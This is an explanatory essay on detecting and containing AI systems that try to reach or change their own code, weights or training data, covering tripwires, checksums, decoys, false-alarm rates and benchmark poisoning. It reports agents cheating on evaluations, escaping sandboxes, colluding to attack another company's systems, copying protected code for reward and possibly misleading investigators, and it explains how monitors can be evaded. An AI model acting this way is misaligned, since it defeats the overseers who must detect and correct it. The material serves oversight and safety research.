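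## Treating an attempt to read the code as an alarm

Reserving some files for people helps only if people find out when a model accesses them. Turchin therefore combines his locks with tripwires, which are monitors that raise an alarm or stop the system when a set condition occurs. In his plan, every alarm stops the AI until its owners decide to restart it.

Such an alarm can be useful even if it misses many attempts. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI has a 1% chance of getting past a lock on each attempt. If it can keep trying, it will almost certainly succeed. But if a monitor catches half of the failed attempts and stops the AI when it does, the chance that the AI gets through first falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5), or about 2%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the alarm actually stops the AI.

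### The triggers that concern code

Turchin lists ten triggers. Most of them concern the AI's goals, plans and patterns of behaviour, but four could reveal an attempt to get at its code:

| Trigger | What would set it off | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or changing source code | Opening or editing a restricted file | Writing a successor from published methods |
| Decoy source code | Opening a false file | An intruder who goes straight to the real file |
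| Checksum | A change to the protected code | Reading the code, or changing data that the code uses |
| Memory or energy use | Loading a second copy of the system | A small edit to the scaffold |

An attempt to read the code can trigger the alarm because editing code normally starts with reading it. An alarm triggered by unusual resource use works best for large files. Turchin puts GPT-3's weights at about 175 gigabytes, so a second copy in memory would be obvious, whereas a copy of 10 megabytes of training code would not stand out from a computer's normal activity.

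Turchin also suggests training a small neural network on the AI's normal behaviour to flag anything unusual. Nobody would have written down the threshold, so the AI could not look it up. Investigators would also be unable to find out from the network what had set off an alarm.

### Checksums

A checksum is a number computed from a file's contents. A monitor compares this number with a stored value. In decimal, the four bytes of the shop's program are 141, 71, 50 and 195, which add up to 457. A simple checksum keeps only the remainder after dividing by 256, which is 201. If somebody raises the fee from 50 to 60 cents, the remainder becomes 211 and the check fails.

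This version is easy to fool. If an unused byte with the value 0 follows the program, an intruder can change it to 246. The total is then 713, the remainder is 201 again, and the check passes. Signed builds avoid this problem because their fingerprints are cryptographic hashes, such as SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash.

An intruder can still attack the check by replacing the stored value or removing the instruction that makes the comparison. Turchin concedes that hackers have easily broken most commercial programs, and says there is "no simple solution here". The check is much safer on a separate machine that the AI cannot write to.

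Checksums also work better for files that rarely change. A released model's weights should stay the same for months, so any mismatch is serious. At a company where AI writes most of the new code, the correct checksum of the training code changes many times a day, and the monitor has to rely on whoever approves the changes.

### Alarms that an AI can study

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of tripwire. A technical tripwire monitors how a program runs, for example whether it has modified itself. A semantic tripwire monitors the content of an AI's thoughts or plans, for example whether it is planning to deceive its developers. All four triggers in the table are technical.

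Either kind of tripwire is weaker if the AI can read it. Suppose a rule stops the AI after 1,000 reads of a restricted folder in one day. An AI that finds this rule in its own memory can stop at 999 and continue the next day. Babcock and colleagues compare a semantic tripwire to an assert statement, a line of code that halts a program if some condition is false. Programmers normally put an assert statement inside the program it checks, but a tripwire should be stored where the AI cannot read it.

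Separation can therefore protect the alarms as well as the code. Babcock and colleagues argue that boundaries inside the system could keep an AI from disabling its tripwires or learning what they are. Turchin goes further and wants the AI not to know that the monitoring exists. This is hard to achieve with a language model trained on web text, because that text probably includes discussions of tripwires and may include Turchin's paper.

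In 2017, Babcock and colleagues thought it was too early to design the content of semantic tripwires, because nobody knew what algorithms an advanced AI would use. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can search that text for signs of trouble. But the search can catch only what the model writes down. In 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models which cheated on its tests often did not mention it in their reasoning. A technical tripwire on a file still works when the model's reasoning leaves out what it is doing.

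### Decoys

Babcock and colleagues suggest drawing on research into honeypots, the decoys that security specialists use to trap intruders, to build false escape routes for an AI. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, set an early honeypot after tracing a 75-cent accounting error to an intruder in 1986. He filled an account with invented documents about a missile-defence network, which kept the intruder connected long enough for telephone engineers to trace the call to Hanover in West Germany.

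How often decoys catch an intruder depends on how the intruder searches. Suppose a store holds 1,000 files, ten of them decoys, and the intruder opens 50 files at random. Each decoy has a 95% chance of not being opened, so the chance that the intruder opens at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the intruder opens 300 files, the chance rises to about 97%. An intruder who already knows where the real file is will open no decoys. Someone searching by name may open a decoy first if its name fits the search.

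Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, puts decoys in tests to catch agents that have seen the answer key. In one of Wahi's systems for automatically improving AI agents, the agents found stored answer keys and passed 100% of their tests, although their true pass rate was 68%. Wahi now plants "canary cases", which no honest agent should pass. For instance, a question might have no answer in the documents, while the key lists a random eight-digit number. An honest agent has a 1 in 100 million chance of guessing that number, so any agent that returns it has almost certainly seen the key.

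A canary case detects the use of stolen information rather than the theft, so it doesn't require a record of who opened which file. An agent that read the answer key and deliberately failed the odd-looking questions would escape detection. Like Ganesan, Wahi also keeps the answers out of the agents' sandboxes, which is safer than relying on a decoy to catch cheating afterwards.

### Three thousand false alarms a day

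An alarm on real code is hard to use because so many programs and people have a good reason to read the code. In an invented example, a company's staff and coding agents read its training code 3,000,000 times a day, and three of those reads are illicit. The company's alarm detects 99% of illicit reads and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones.

| Kind of read | Reads a day | Share flagged | Alarms a day |
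|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 3 | 99% | about 3 |
| Legitimate | 2,999,997 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is genuine, even though the alarm is very accurate by most standards. If each one takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 500 hours of work a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may ignore or switch off tripwires that seem to produce false alarms, which would be understandable with so many false alarms.

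The alarm already catches nearly every illicit read, so making it more sensitive would not help. The company would have to cut false alarms from one in a thousand legitimate reads to one in a million before half of the alarms were genuine.

If one illicit reader and five careless ones open a decoy among the training files in a day, one alarm in six is genuine. That is about 170 times the share for the alarm on real code, and a single employee can check all six in an hour. Although the alarm on real code also flags the two illicit readers that the decoy misses, the staff would have to find all three among 3,000 others.

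Reading the code is evidence of wrongdoing only to the extent that an illicit reader is more likely to do it than an honest one. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a case where this difference was small. On SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark used with the Darwin Gödel Machine, some agents searched a project's version history and found information about later versions of the code they were supposed to fix. Programmers routinely search version histories, often to find when a bug first appeared, so an alarm on such searches would frequently go off during honest work.

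CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, discovered that agents had found the solution to a security exercise in a settings file, where somebody had left it by accident. The agents had permission to read the file, so an alarm that reacted only to refused requests would not have gone off.

An attempt to read a file is more informative when there are few legitimate reasons to read it. Moving the file out of the agents' workspace leaves far fewer legitimate reads to rule out, which helps even if the access controls on the new location are imperfect. For example, if agents' accounts are denied access to the weights file, any request from one of them deserves immediate attention. The same applies to a scorer stored away from the agents it grades.

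Developers can't treat every read as an alarm when the training code is something agents are supposed to edit. They could instead compare each read with the agent's task, and flag an agent that opens the training objective while fixing a web page. This would probably reduce false alarms, but some would remain, because bugs often have causes in unexpected places and a good programmer will look there.

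### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

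Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. Within hours of setting up their message board, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. They did not simply submit it, because they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and disqualify flags obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not implemented that check.

METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their scorer worked, hoping to find clues in the records of other test runs. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions. METR's explanation fits the sequence of events better, because the agents could already produce the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

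METR's evidence has limits, however. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to cover, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

#### What an alarm on the scorer could have shown

An alarm on the scorer's files could have given OpenAI a clear early warning. Solving an ExploitGym task does not require reading the scorer, so even a few attempts to read it would have been suspicious. METR found that tampering with the grading process was one of the agents' main projects before they attacked Hugging Face. The agents set up the message board on 8 July and began the attack on 11 July, so an alarm on the scorer might have come two or three days before the break-in.

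But much of the agents' research would not have touched those files. They took their idea of the scorer partly from the publicly available paper on ExploitGym and looked for further clues on another company's computers. An alarm on OpenAI's copy of the scorer would have detected neither. It also could not have shown whether an agent wanted to cheat on a test or do something worse.

Keeping the scorer secret protected the test scores but gave the agents a reason to look elsewhere. If they had read the scorer, they would have learned that the check they feared did not exist, and they could have submitted their flags and received false passes. Because they could not read it, they kept searching, and that search led them to Hugging Face.

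An alarm also needs a trustworthy record. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained small experiments in which the recorded command or output differed from the real one. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless METR's transcripts differed from those logs. Either way, the machine that stores a file should itself record who reads it, just as the Infinity Machine's kernel itself logs the agents' tool calls.

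#### The alarms that did go off

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already exchanging messages. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, another alert led investigators to discover that agents had gained administrator rights over an internal service. OpenAI took that service offline and blocked the routes it had found, but resumed the tests on 7 July.

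The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

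This was the weak assumption in the calculation at the start of this section, because the AI can keep trying if the run continues after an alarm. Turchin's rule that every alarm stops the system would have ended the run on 27 June, but it would be unworkable for an alarm that goes off 3,000 times a day. Automatic shutdown is practical only where false alarms are rare. Elsewhere, a developer might block only the action that set off the alarm until a person reviews it, as the Infinity Machine does with suspiciously large gains.

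OpenAI is now adding "deception-based tripwires", along with programs that regularly test its controls and a tool for halting evaluations quickly. A fake scorer file would have been a good decoy in July, because so many agents were looking for the real one. But a decoy may work only once on agents that can communicate. On the July message board, some agents warned newcomers not to look at the flags, for fear that the scorer would disqualify them, and they could have warned each other about a decoy the same way.

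The unsolvable tasks could have worked like Wahi's canary cases. OpenAI's models have never produced a correct solution to 198 of the 898 tasks, so a pass on any of them would have been a reason to investigate. But those tasks also seem to have provoked much of the cheating. They made up 22% of the test and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A developer who plants impossible tasks to catch cheating may get more of it, and should plant them only in an environment that can withstand the attempts.

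### How often models seek protected code or weights

In tests, agents often try to get around the rules of an evaluation. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. According to CyberScoop, these figures include searching the internet for solutions and attacking unrelated systems as well as probing the evaluation software, so the share of runs in which a model targeted the scorer can be no higher.

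Such rates make an alarm far more useful in tests than in everyday programming. Suppose that 126 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that an alarm detects 99% of the cheating runs. Suppose also that each honest run includes 100 reads, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The alarm will flag about 125 cheating runs and 83 honest ones, so about six in ten alarms are genuine, compared with one in 1,000 in the training code example.

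It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no connection. But NIST cites an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made standard tests impossible to pass honestly. Some leading models then cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. The tasks may explain the difference, since a capable model can pass an ordinary test without cheating.

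An alarm on attempts to reach protected source code can reveal cases that inspecting the finished code would miss. *RecreationWorld* (2026) tests agents that have to rebuild existing software, and its audit checked both for attempts to cross the evaluation's boundaries and for copied lines in the finished code. Agents sometimes tried to cross the boundaries, but the audit found no large-scale copying. However, comparing lines cannot detect code that an agent has copied and then reworded.

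OpenAI describes a more successful attempt during training. An agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied the code exactly and received a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. An alarm on reads of the original library could have prevented that reward. Failing to detect such a read during training can do lasting damage, because the reward makes another attempt more likely.

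Researchers who study whether a model will steal its own weights usually have to create an opportunity, much as Stoll did for his intruder. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) includes a test in which a model finds a note among its routine records. According to the note, the model has discovered a way to copy its weights to an outside server, and its developer plans to retrain it on data for domestic surveillance. In another version, the data is for homework help that resembles cheating, which gives the model a much weaker motive. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would, so a low rate of attempted theft is reassuring only if the scenario is convincing.

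The evidence is firmer on whether models can copy weights when told to. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), researchers instructed agents to break into a prepared computer and install a working copy of their model elsewhere. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with about 122 billion weights, succeeded in 9 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse, or 19%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 33%. Because the agents were following instructions, these runs do not show how inclined models are to copy weights on their own.

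The intermediate results also suggest that an alarm would be most useful while the agent is searching for the model's files. The agents gained full control of the first computer in 64% of the runs, but the second agent, whose job was to make the copy, found the model's files in only 26%. An agent that has to search for its weights is likely to open other files first, and a few decoys among them could expose it before it starts copying.

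## Training data as a route to self-modification

An alarm on code or weights does not go off if somebody changes a system by changing its training data. In Karpathy's microgpt, replacing the list of first names with a list of towns would produce a model that invents town names. The program would be unchanged, so its checksum would still match, and the person who swapped the lists would not need to open the weights.

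Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds also learn from data, namely the tasks they practise on and the scores they get. These determine which edits are kept, so whoever chooses the tasks influences the next version without touching the agent's code. Turchin's five blocks do not prevent this.

### A compiler that hides its own changes

A program's behaviour can depend on something that its source code does not contain. Ken Thompson gave the classic example in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). The example relies on programmers writing the C compiler in C itself and using the old compiler to compile the source code of a new one.

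Thompson begins with a harmless case. Suppose programmers want the compiler to accept `\v` as the symbol for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They write 11 into the compiler's source code and compile it. In the next version they can replace the 11 with `\v`, because the installed compiler already translates `\v` correctly. The number 11 has disappeared from the source code, but every later compiler inherits it from the executable code of the one before. He calls this as close to a "learning" program as he has seen.

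The same trick can hide an attack:

1. Thompson changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that opens every account.
2. He adds a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles its own source code.
3. He compiles this source code and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. He deletes both changes from the source code.

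Anyone who now inspects the source code of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong, but the installed compiler puts both changes back every time somebody recompiles it. To do so, it needs a description of its own changes, which Thompson supplies with a quine, like the Python line that prints itself. Signed builds would not help if the build service used this compiler. The signature would correctly confirm that the login program came from the approved source code, but the program would still accept the secret password.

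### Agents that learn from poisoned tasks

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (September 2026), computer security researchers Roesner and Kohno tested whether a similar attack works on agents that write their own next versions. They assumed an attacker who can supply the benchmark tasks but cannot change the agent or its language model. For example, the attacker might publish a benchmark and wait for a developer to use it.

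The attacks targeted three agents that keep their weights fixed and change only their scaffolds. The first was the Darwin Gödel Machine. The second, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), uses three AI reviewers to examine each proposed change. The third, Hyperagents, is a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine in which one agent edits the instructions of another.

Each of the five tasks in the main poisoned benchmark asked for a short program that fetches a web page over a secure connection. Such a program normally checks the server's certificate, a digital document that helps it detect impostors. The test servers used certificates that no recognised authority had signed, so a program could pass only by skipping the check.

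Skipping the check is sometimes reasonable, for instance on a company's internal test server, so the tasks did not look malicious. The agents failed some of them, examined the records and changed their scaffolds to get around the failures. The Darwin Gödel Machine built a tool that supplied ready-made code without the check, while the other two agents wrote instructions to leave it out. These changes were kept because scores rose.

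Roesner and Kohno then gave each evolved agent ten neutral tasks, three times each. The servers in these tasks had valid certificates, so there was no reason to skip the check. The table shows how many of the 30 programs were insecure for each run.

| Agent | Language model | After poisoned tasks | After clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
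| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | no run |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | no run |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

Roesner and Kohno obtained their result for the Darwin Gödel Machine with a modified prompt, which a real attacker in their scenario could not have changed. The original prompt tells the agent to propose general improvements rather than fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials the agent never produced the kind of tool the attack needs. They therefore rewrote the prompt to encourage such tools. The attacks on SICA and Hyperagents required no such change.

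Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote no insecure programs in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but every program it wrote in the other two scaffolds was insecure. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that resists the attack in one scaffold will resist it in another.

The behaviour generalised beyond one type of task. When fetching a page was a minor step in a larger job, such as installing a software package, contaminated agents still skipped the check in 10 to 15 of 15 programs. Agents also learned from a second benchmark to skip checking a digital signature, and then did so in 43 of 48 neutral programs with the Darwin Gödel Machine, 35 with Hyperagents and 15 with SICA.

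Other attempts failed. Roesner and Kohno began with five kinds of security flaw and dropped three after preliminary tests. The fourth, a hidden back door, rarely worked because the models treated it as specific to the task. The fifth, skipping a certificate check, spread more easily, probably because models have learned it from ordinary programming and it causes no visible errors on neutral tasks.

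### How long the contamination lasted

To see whether the flaw would disappear, Roesner and Kohno let one contaminated agent of each type keep evolving on other benchmarks for roughly as many rounds of editing as it had already completed. They then counted again how many of 30 programs were insecure.

| Later benchmark | Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tasks with valid certificates | 28 | 30 | 30 |
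| General security tasks, plus one on certificates | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Clean tasks did not help. A program that skips the check fetches pages from honest servers as well as one that performs it, so both get full marks and selection does not favor removing the flaw. The targeted tasks worked much better, but the developer has to know about the flaw to write them. Even with these tasks, only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA limited the instruction to certain cases, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but kept the unsafe one.

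This persistence is the main similarity to Thompson's compiler. In both cases a corrupted version helps to produce the next one, so removing the original cause is not enough. But Thompson's attack works every time and leaves no trace in the source code, whereas the benchmark attack depends on the model and the scaffold, and anyone who reads the evolved scaffold can find the instruction to skip the check.

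Poisoned data that changed a network's weights would resemble Thompson's attack more closely, because nobody could find the flaw by reading the weights. If the network then wrote code or training data for its successor, it might pass the flaw on. Roesner and Kohno did not test this because they kept the weights fixed.

### What might have stopped the attack

Locking the agents' code would not have prevented the contamination, because the agents changed only what their designers allowed them to change. The Infinity Machine's kernel protects the scorer from the agents, but it would also protect a poisoned benchmark. Its rule that a person reviews any gain above 0.3 might have helped, because with five tasks, an edit that turns two failures into passes raises the score by 0.4.

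Weak separation can also make contamination more likely. Roesner and Kohno found that the Hyperagents containers held the hidden tests and reference solutions in the project's version history. In early runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the history and read the insecure solutions, which made the model more susceptible to the attack. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the same fault, and the researchers removed the history from both systems before the main experiments.

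Roesner and Kohno suggest that developers tell agents to look for general improvements and give them explicit guidance on security. They also suggest combining any external benchmark with an internal one that rewards secure code. Standard security scanners could check both the benchmark and the evolved agent. Such scanners would easily have found the missing certificate checks, though an attacker might choose a subtler flaw.

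They also recommend review, but SICA's runs show how review can fail. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three reviewers endorsed skipping the check every time because it raised the score. In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent that proposed changes called the rule a "security anti-pattern" and tried to soften it. The reviewers only asked for simpler wording, and the rule stayed.

Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer whose only job was to veto insecure changes. It approved the first insecure change, reasoning that the change applied only to test environments, and half of the evolved agent's programs on neutral tasks were insecure. In the next round, it insisted on trying the secure method first, and all the programs were safe. They suggest a veto that the system enforces regardless of the score. They also cite work by others in which even limited human supervision made self-changing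 agents safer.

### A model that writes its own lessons

Guarding existing training data keeps outsiders and agents from altering it, but a language model can also write new data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) introduce SEAL, a system in which a model writes the examples for its own fine-tuning. They call each set of examples a self-edit.

In their main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, learned facts from short passages of text:

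1. The model reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it. If a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of construction, the model might write that construction began in 1924.
2. A training program fine-tunes an adapter on these statements.
3. The model, with the adapter, answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The system tries five self-edits for each passage and picks the one that leads to the best answers.
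5. It trains the model to write more self-edits like the successful ones, and the loop starts again.

The first four steps change what the model knows, and the fifth improves its ability to write lessons for itself. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds with 50 passages each, then tested the model on new passages, first one at a time and then with 200 in a single training run.

| Fine-tuning data | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
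|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's statements, before any practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's statements, after practice (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Fine-tuning on the passage alone did almost nothing, so the gains came from how the model restated the facts. Practice in writing lessons added 7.3 percentage points with one passage and 2.8 with 200. The small model's lessons were about as useful as those from GPT-4.1, a large and much stronger model, though its lead with one passage was too small to mean much.

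A second experiment used visual puzzles in which a model sees a few solved grids and has to work out the rule. A small Llama model chose from a list of ways to create more examples, such as rotating the grids, and picked settings for the training program, rather than writing free text. Without fine-tuning, it solved none of the puzzles. Fine-tuned using its own choices, it found the right answer in 20% of attempts before practice and 72.5% afterwards. With the best settings found by people, it solved every puzzle. The test used only eight puzzles with five attempts each, and Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings.

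SEAL is far from runaway self-improvement. After two rounds, further rounds brought diminishing gains, much as with Yampolskiy's hypothetical optimiser. When the model learned a series of passages, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. Testing a single self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, so testing the 250 self-edits in one round one at a time would take two to three hours.

Restricting access to the model's original training data would not have affected SEAL, because its loop never uses that data. The model took new facts from passages in its input and used its weights to restate them. The researchers controlled the loop by supplying the test questions, fixing the training procedure and deciding when to run it. They suggest that a future version could write its own questions, which would remove one of these controls.

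A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects data or rewrites the scaffold. Like SEAL, it limits the model to writing data and choosing training settings, and a fixed procedure changes the weights. A developer who wants to stop a model from retraining itself should therefore restrict access to that procedure and the computing power it needs, since an agent that can start a training run can write the data for it.

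A ban on all model-written data would be hard to reconcile with current practice, since Weston and Foerster call synthetic data a standard building block of leading models. Developers could still record which model wrote each example, so that if a model turns out to be contaminated, they can remove that model's examples.

### What the weights keep

Training also copies some of the text into the model's weights, so a closed store does not hold the only copy of that text. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text word for word, including one that contained a person's contact details. Anyone allowed to query a model may therefore be able to recover parts of a dataset they have no permission to open.

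The copy of the training data in the weights is far from complete. Nanochat's 561 million weights take up about 1.1 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the first stage of its training uses about 24 gigabytes of text, too much for the weights to hold word for word. Passages that occur many times in the training data are the most likely to be stored intact.

A model's ability to recite its training data matters more for privacy and trade secrets than for self-modification. A model that lacks training examples can write new ones about anything it has learned, as SEAL did, so it doesn't need the original wording. To keep a subject out of those examples, developers would have to keep it out of the model's weights.

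### Removing a subject before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep biological knowledge that could be relevant to weapons out of a model's weights by filtering its training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on all the data and some on filtered data. They measured the models' knowledge with questions that stand in for truly dangerous information.

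Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of about 6,000 listed terms, such as the names of certain viruses. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A weaker version used a second program to check some of the flagged documents and restore harmless ones. The researchers estimated that even the most thorough combination of filters they considered would have added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

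The unfiltered model scored 43.2% on four-choice questions that other models could not guess from the answers alone, while the filtered models scored 34.7% and 33.9%. Random guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder test in which a model could not compare the possible answers. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

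The filtered models also resisted relearning the subject, even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much training in absolute terms. They think an attacker would find it harder to get good data than to train for longer, which is another reason to control access to such data.

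The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it was supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. With the summary in the prompt, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, an additional safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, made it harder for the models to use the summary. But no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning together with the text in the prompt.

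Filtering therefore leaves the ability to read and reason about a subject largely intact. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model's weights private could make use of this weakness by storing sensitive knowledge in a database and letting the model consult it only when working for trusted users. The company could then control access to the knowledge, because it would be in the database rather than spread across billions of weights.

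### Filtering single words

Filtering out whole documents misses stray sentences on the filtered subject in documents about something else, and models can learn from them. GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights.

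The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They were slightly worse at biology, a neighbouring subject, but not at other subjects. The researchers calculated that an ordinary model would need only about one seven-thousandth as much computing as the largest token-filtered model to predict medical text equally well, and about one thirtieth as much as the largest document-filtered model. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models, although even the largest model tested was small, at 1.8 billion weights.

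Neither study filtered out AI research, the knowledge that Turchin wants to withhold from an AI. The results suggest that developers could reduce what a model knows about AI research, though this would make it somewhat worse at programming. But a coding agent that works on training code would get much of that knowledge back from its input, because the code shows how training works, just as the summaries explained the biology.

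Filtering may also do little to change a model's inclinations. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text from training data has not reliably made models safer, and they suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies. If they are right, a model trained without any text about self-improvement would know less about how to improve itself but might be just as inclined to try.

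Models also helped to choose the data in both studies. A Llama model compiled the list of forbidden terms for O'Brien and colleagues, and Claude models helped to label examples for Rathi and Radford. People can't read hundreds of millions of documents by hand, so developers will probably keep delegating this work. A model that sorts training data for its successor can influence that successor without access to code or weights, and people would have to check samples of its decisions to notice a bias.

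## Models that produce a new network for each task

Some systems produce new weights, or a whole new network, for each task. One could object that locking the program, its weights and its training data then protects the wrong thing, because the network that performs the task did not exist when the developer locked the files.

Two remarks in Turchin's 2018 draft come close to this objection, though he does not make it. He notes that for neural networks, learning and changing the program are similar. If so, a lock that allows learning also allows some reprogramming. He also mentions PathNet, a 2017 system from DeepMind, as a program that chooses the right architecture for a particular task.

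PathNet is a large network made of modules arranged in layers, and each task uses only some of them. An evolutionary search tries different paths through the modules, trains them and keeps the ones that score best. Before the next task, the program freezes the weights on the winning path and searches for a new path, which may run through frozen modules. Three layers of ten modules, with three modules in use per layer, give 120³, or about 1.7 million, possible paths. A list of nine module numbers specifies a path, and the search program stays the same throughout.

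In 2018, Turchin did not consider this kind of change very dangerous. He thought writing a small program for each new task might be the safest way for an AI to solve many problems, and that it would give the AI no recursive power. By 2021, he was warning that an AI becomes hard to contain if it can create other AIs.

### A model that edited its own design

Sheng and Padmanabhan (2022), in *Self-Programming Artificial Intelligence Using Code-Generating Language Models*, describe a small language model that rewrote the source code defining its own architecture. Each round had four steps:

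1. A training program trained the model on pairs of short programs. The second program in each pair was the first with one random change, such as an extra layer.
2. The model received its own source code and wrote eight altered versions.
3. The program ran each version, discarded any that produced errors, and briefly trained the others on 1,024 examples.
4. It kept the version with the lowest loss, or the original if none was better, and used that code to build and train the next model.

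The first model had two layers for reading text, two for writing it, and an internal width of 1,024. One sample edit increased the width to 1,331. Sheng and Padmanabhan ran ten rounds. They claim to have built the first practical self-programming AI.

The claim is overstated. The model had learned to make random changes to a few numbers, so its edits were also more or less random. The improvement came from testing eight versions and keeping the best, as in the genetic algorithms that Yampolskiy classifies as self-improvement without recursion.

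Locking the source code would have stopped this loop, because the model needed its own code as input. But the code in the sample edit is only five lines long and relies on a public library, so a current language model could write something similar without seeing the original.

In a second experiment, Sheng and Padmanabhan trained a model of the same type to write networks that recognise images. The model started from a very simple network and added layers suited to images over several rounds. Accuracy rose from about 92% to 98% on handwritten digits, from 70% to 87% on a larger set of handwritten characters, and from 20% to 70% on small colour photographs. Some of each rise may come from ordinary training rather than better designs, since they measured the gains over training epochs. The results on photographs were far below the best at the time.

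The second experiment fits the objection better than the first. The code-writing model produced new networks for three tasks while its own files stayed the same, so an alarm on those files would not have gone off. However, the image networks could not write code and did not help the model design the next network. The system gained abilities without getting better at improving itself, roughly as Turchin had expected of programs written for single tasks.

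### How an adapter changes a network

Training a whole network for each task is expensive, so many systems add an adapter to an existing network instead. The most common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. *PRISP* (2026) gives the formula for one matrix of weights, W:

W′ = W + BA

W stays frozen, and training changes only the two smaller matrices, A and B. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains 16,777,216 weights. In a rank-8 adapter, A is 8 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 8, so together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.39% as many as W.

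A condenses the 4,096 input numbers to 8, and B expands those 8 into corrections to all 4,096 outputs. The adapter can therefore change every output, but only by adding combinations of eight patterns.

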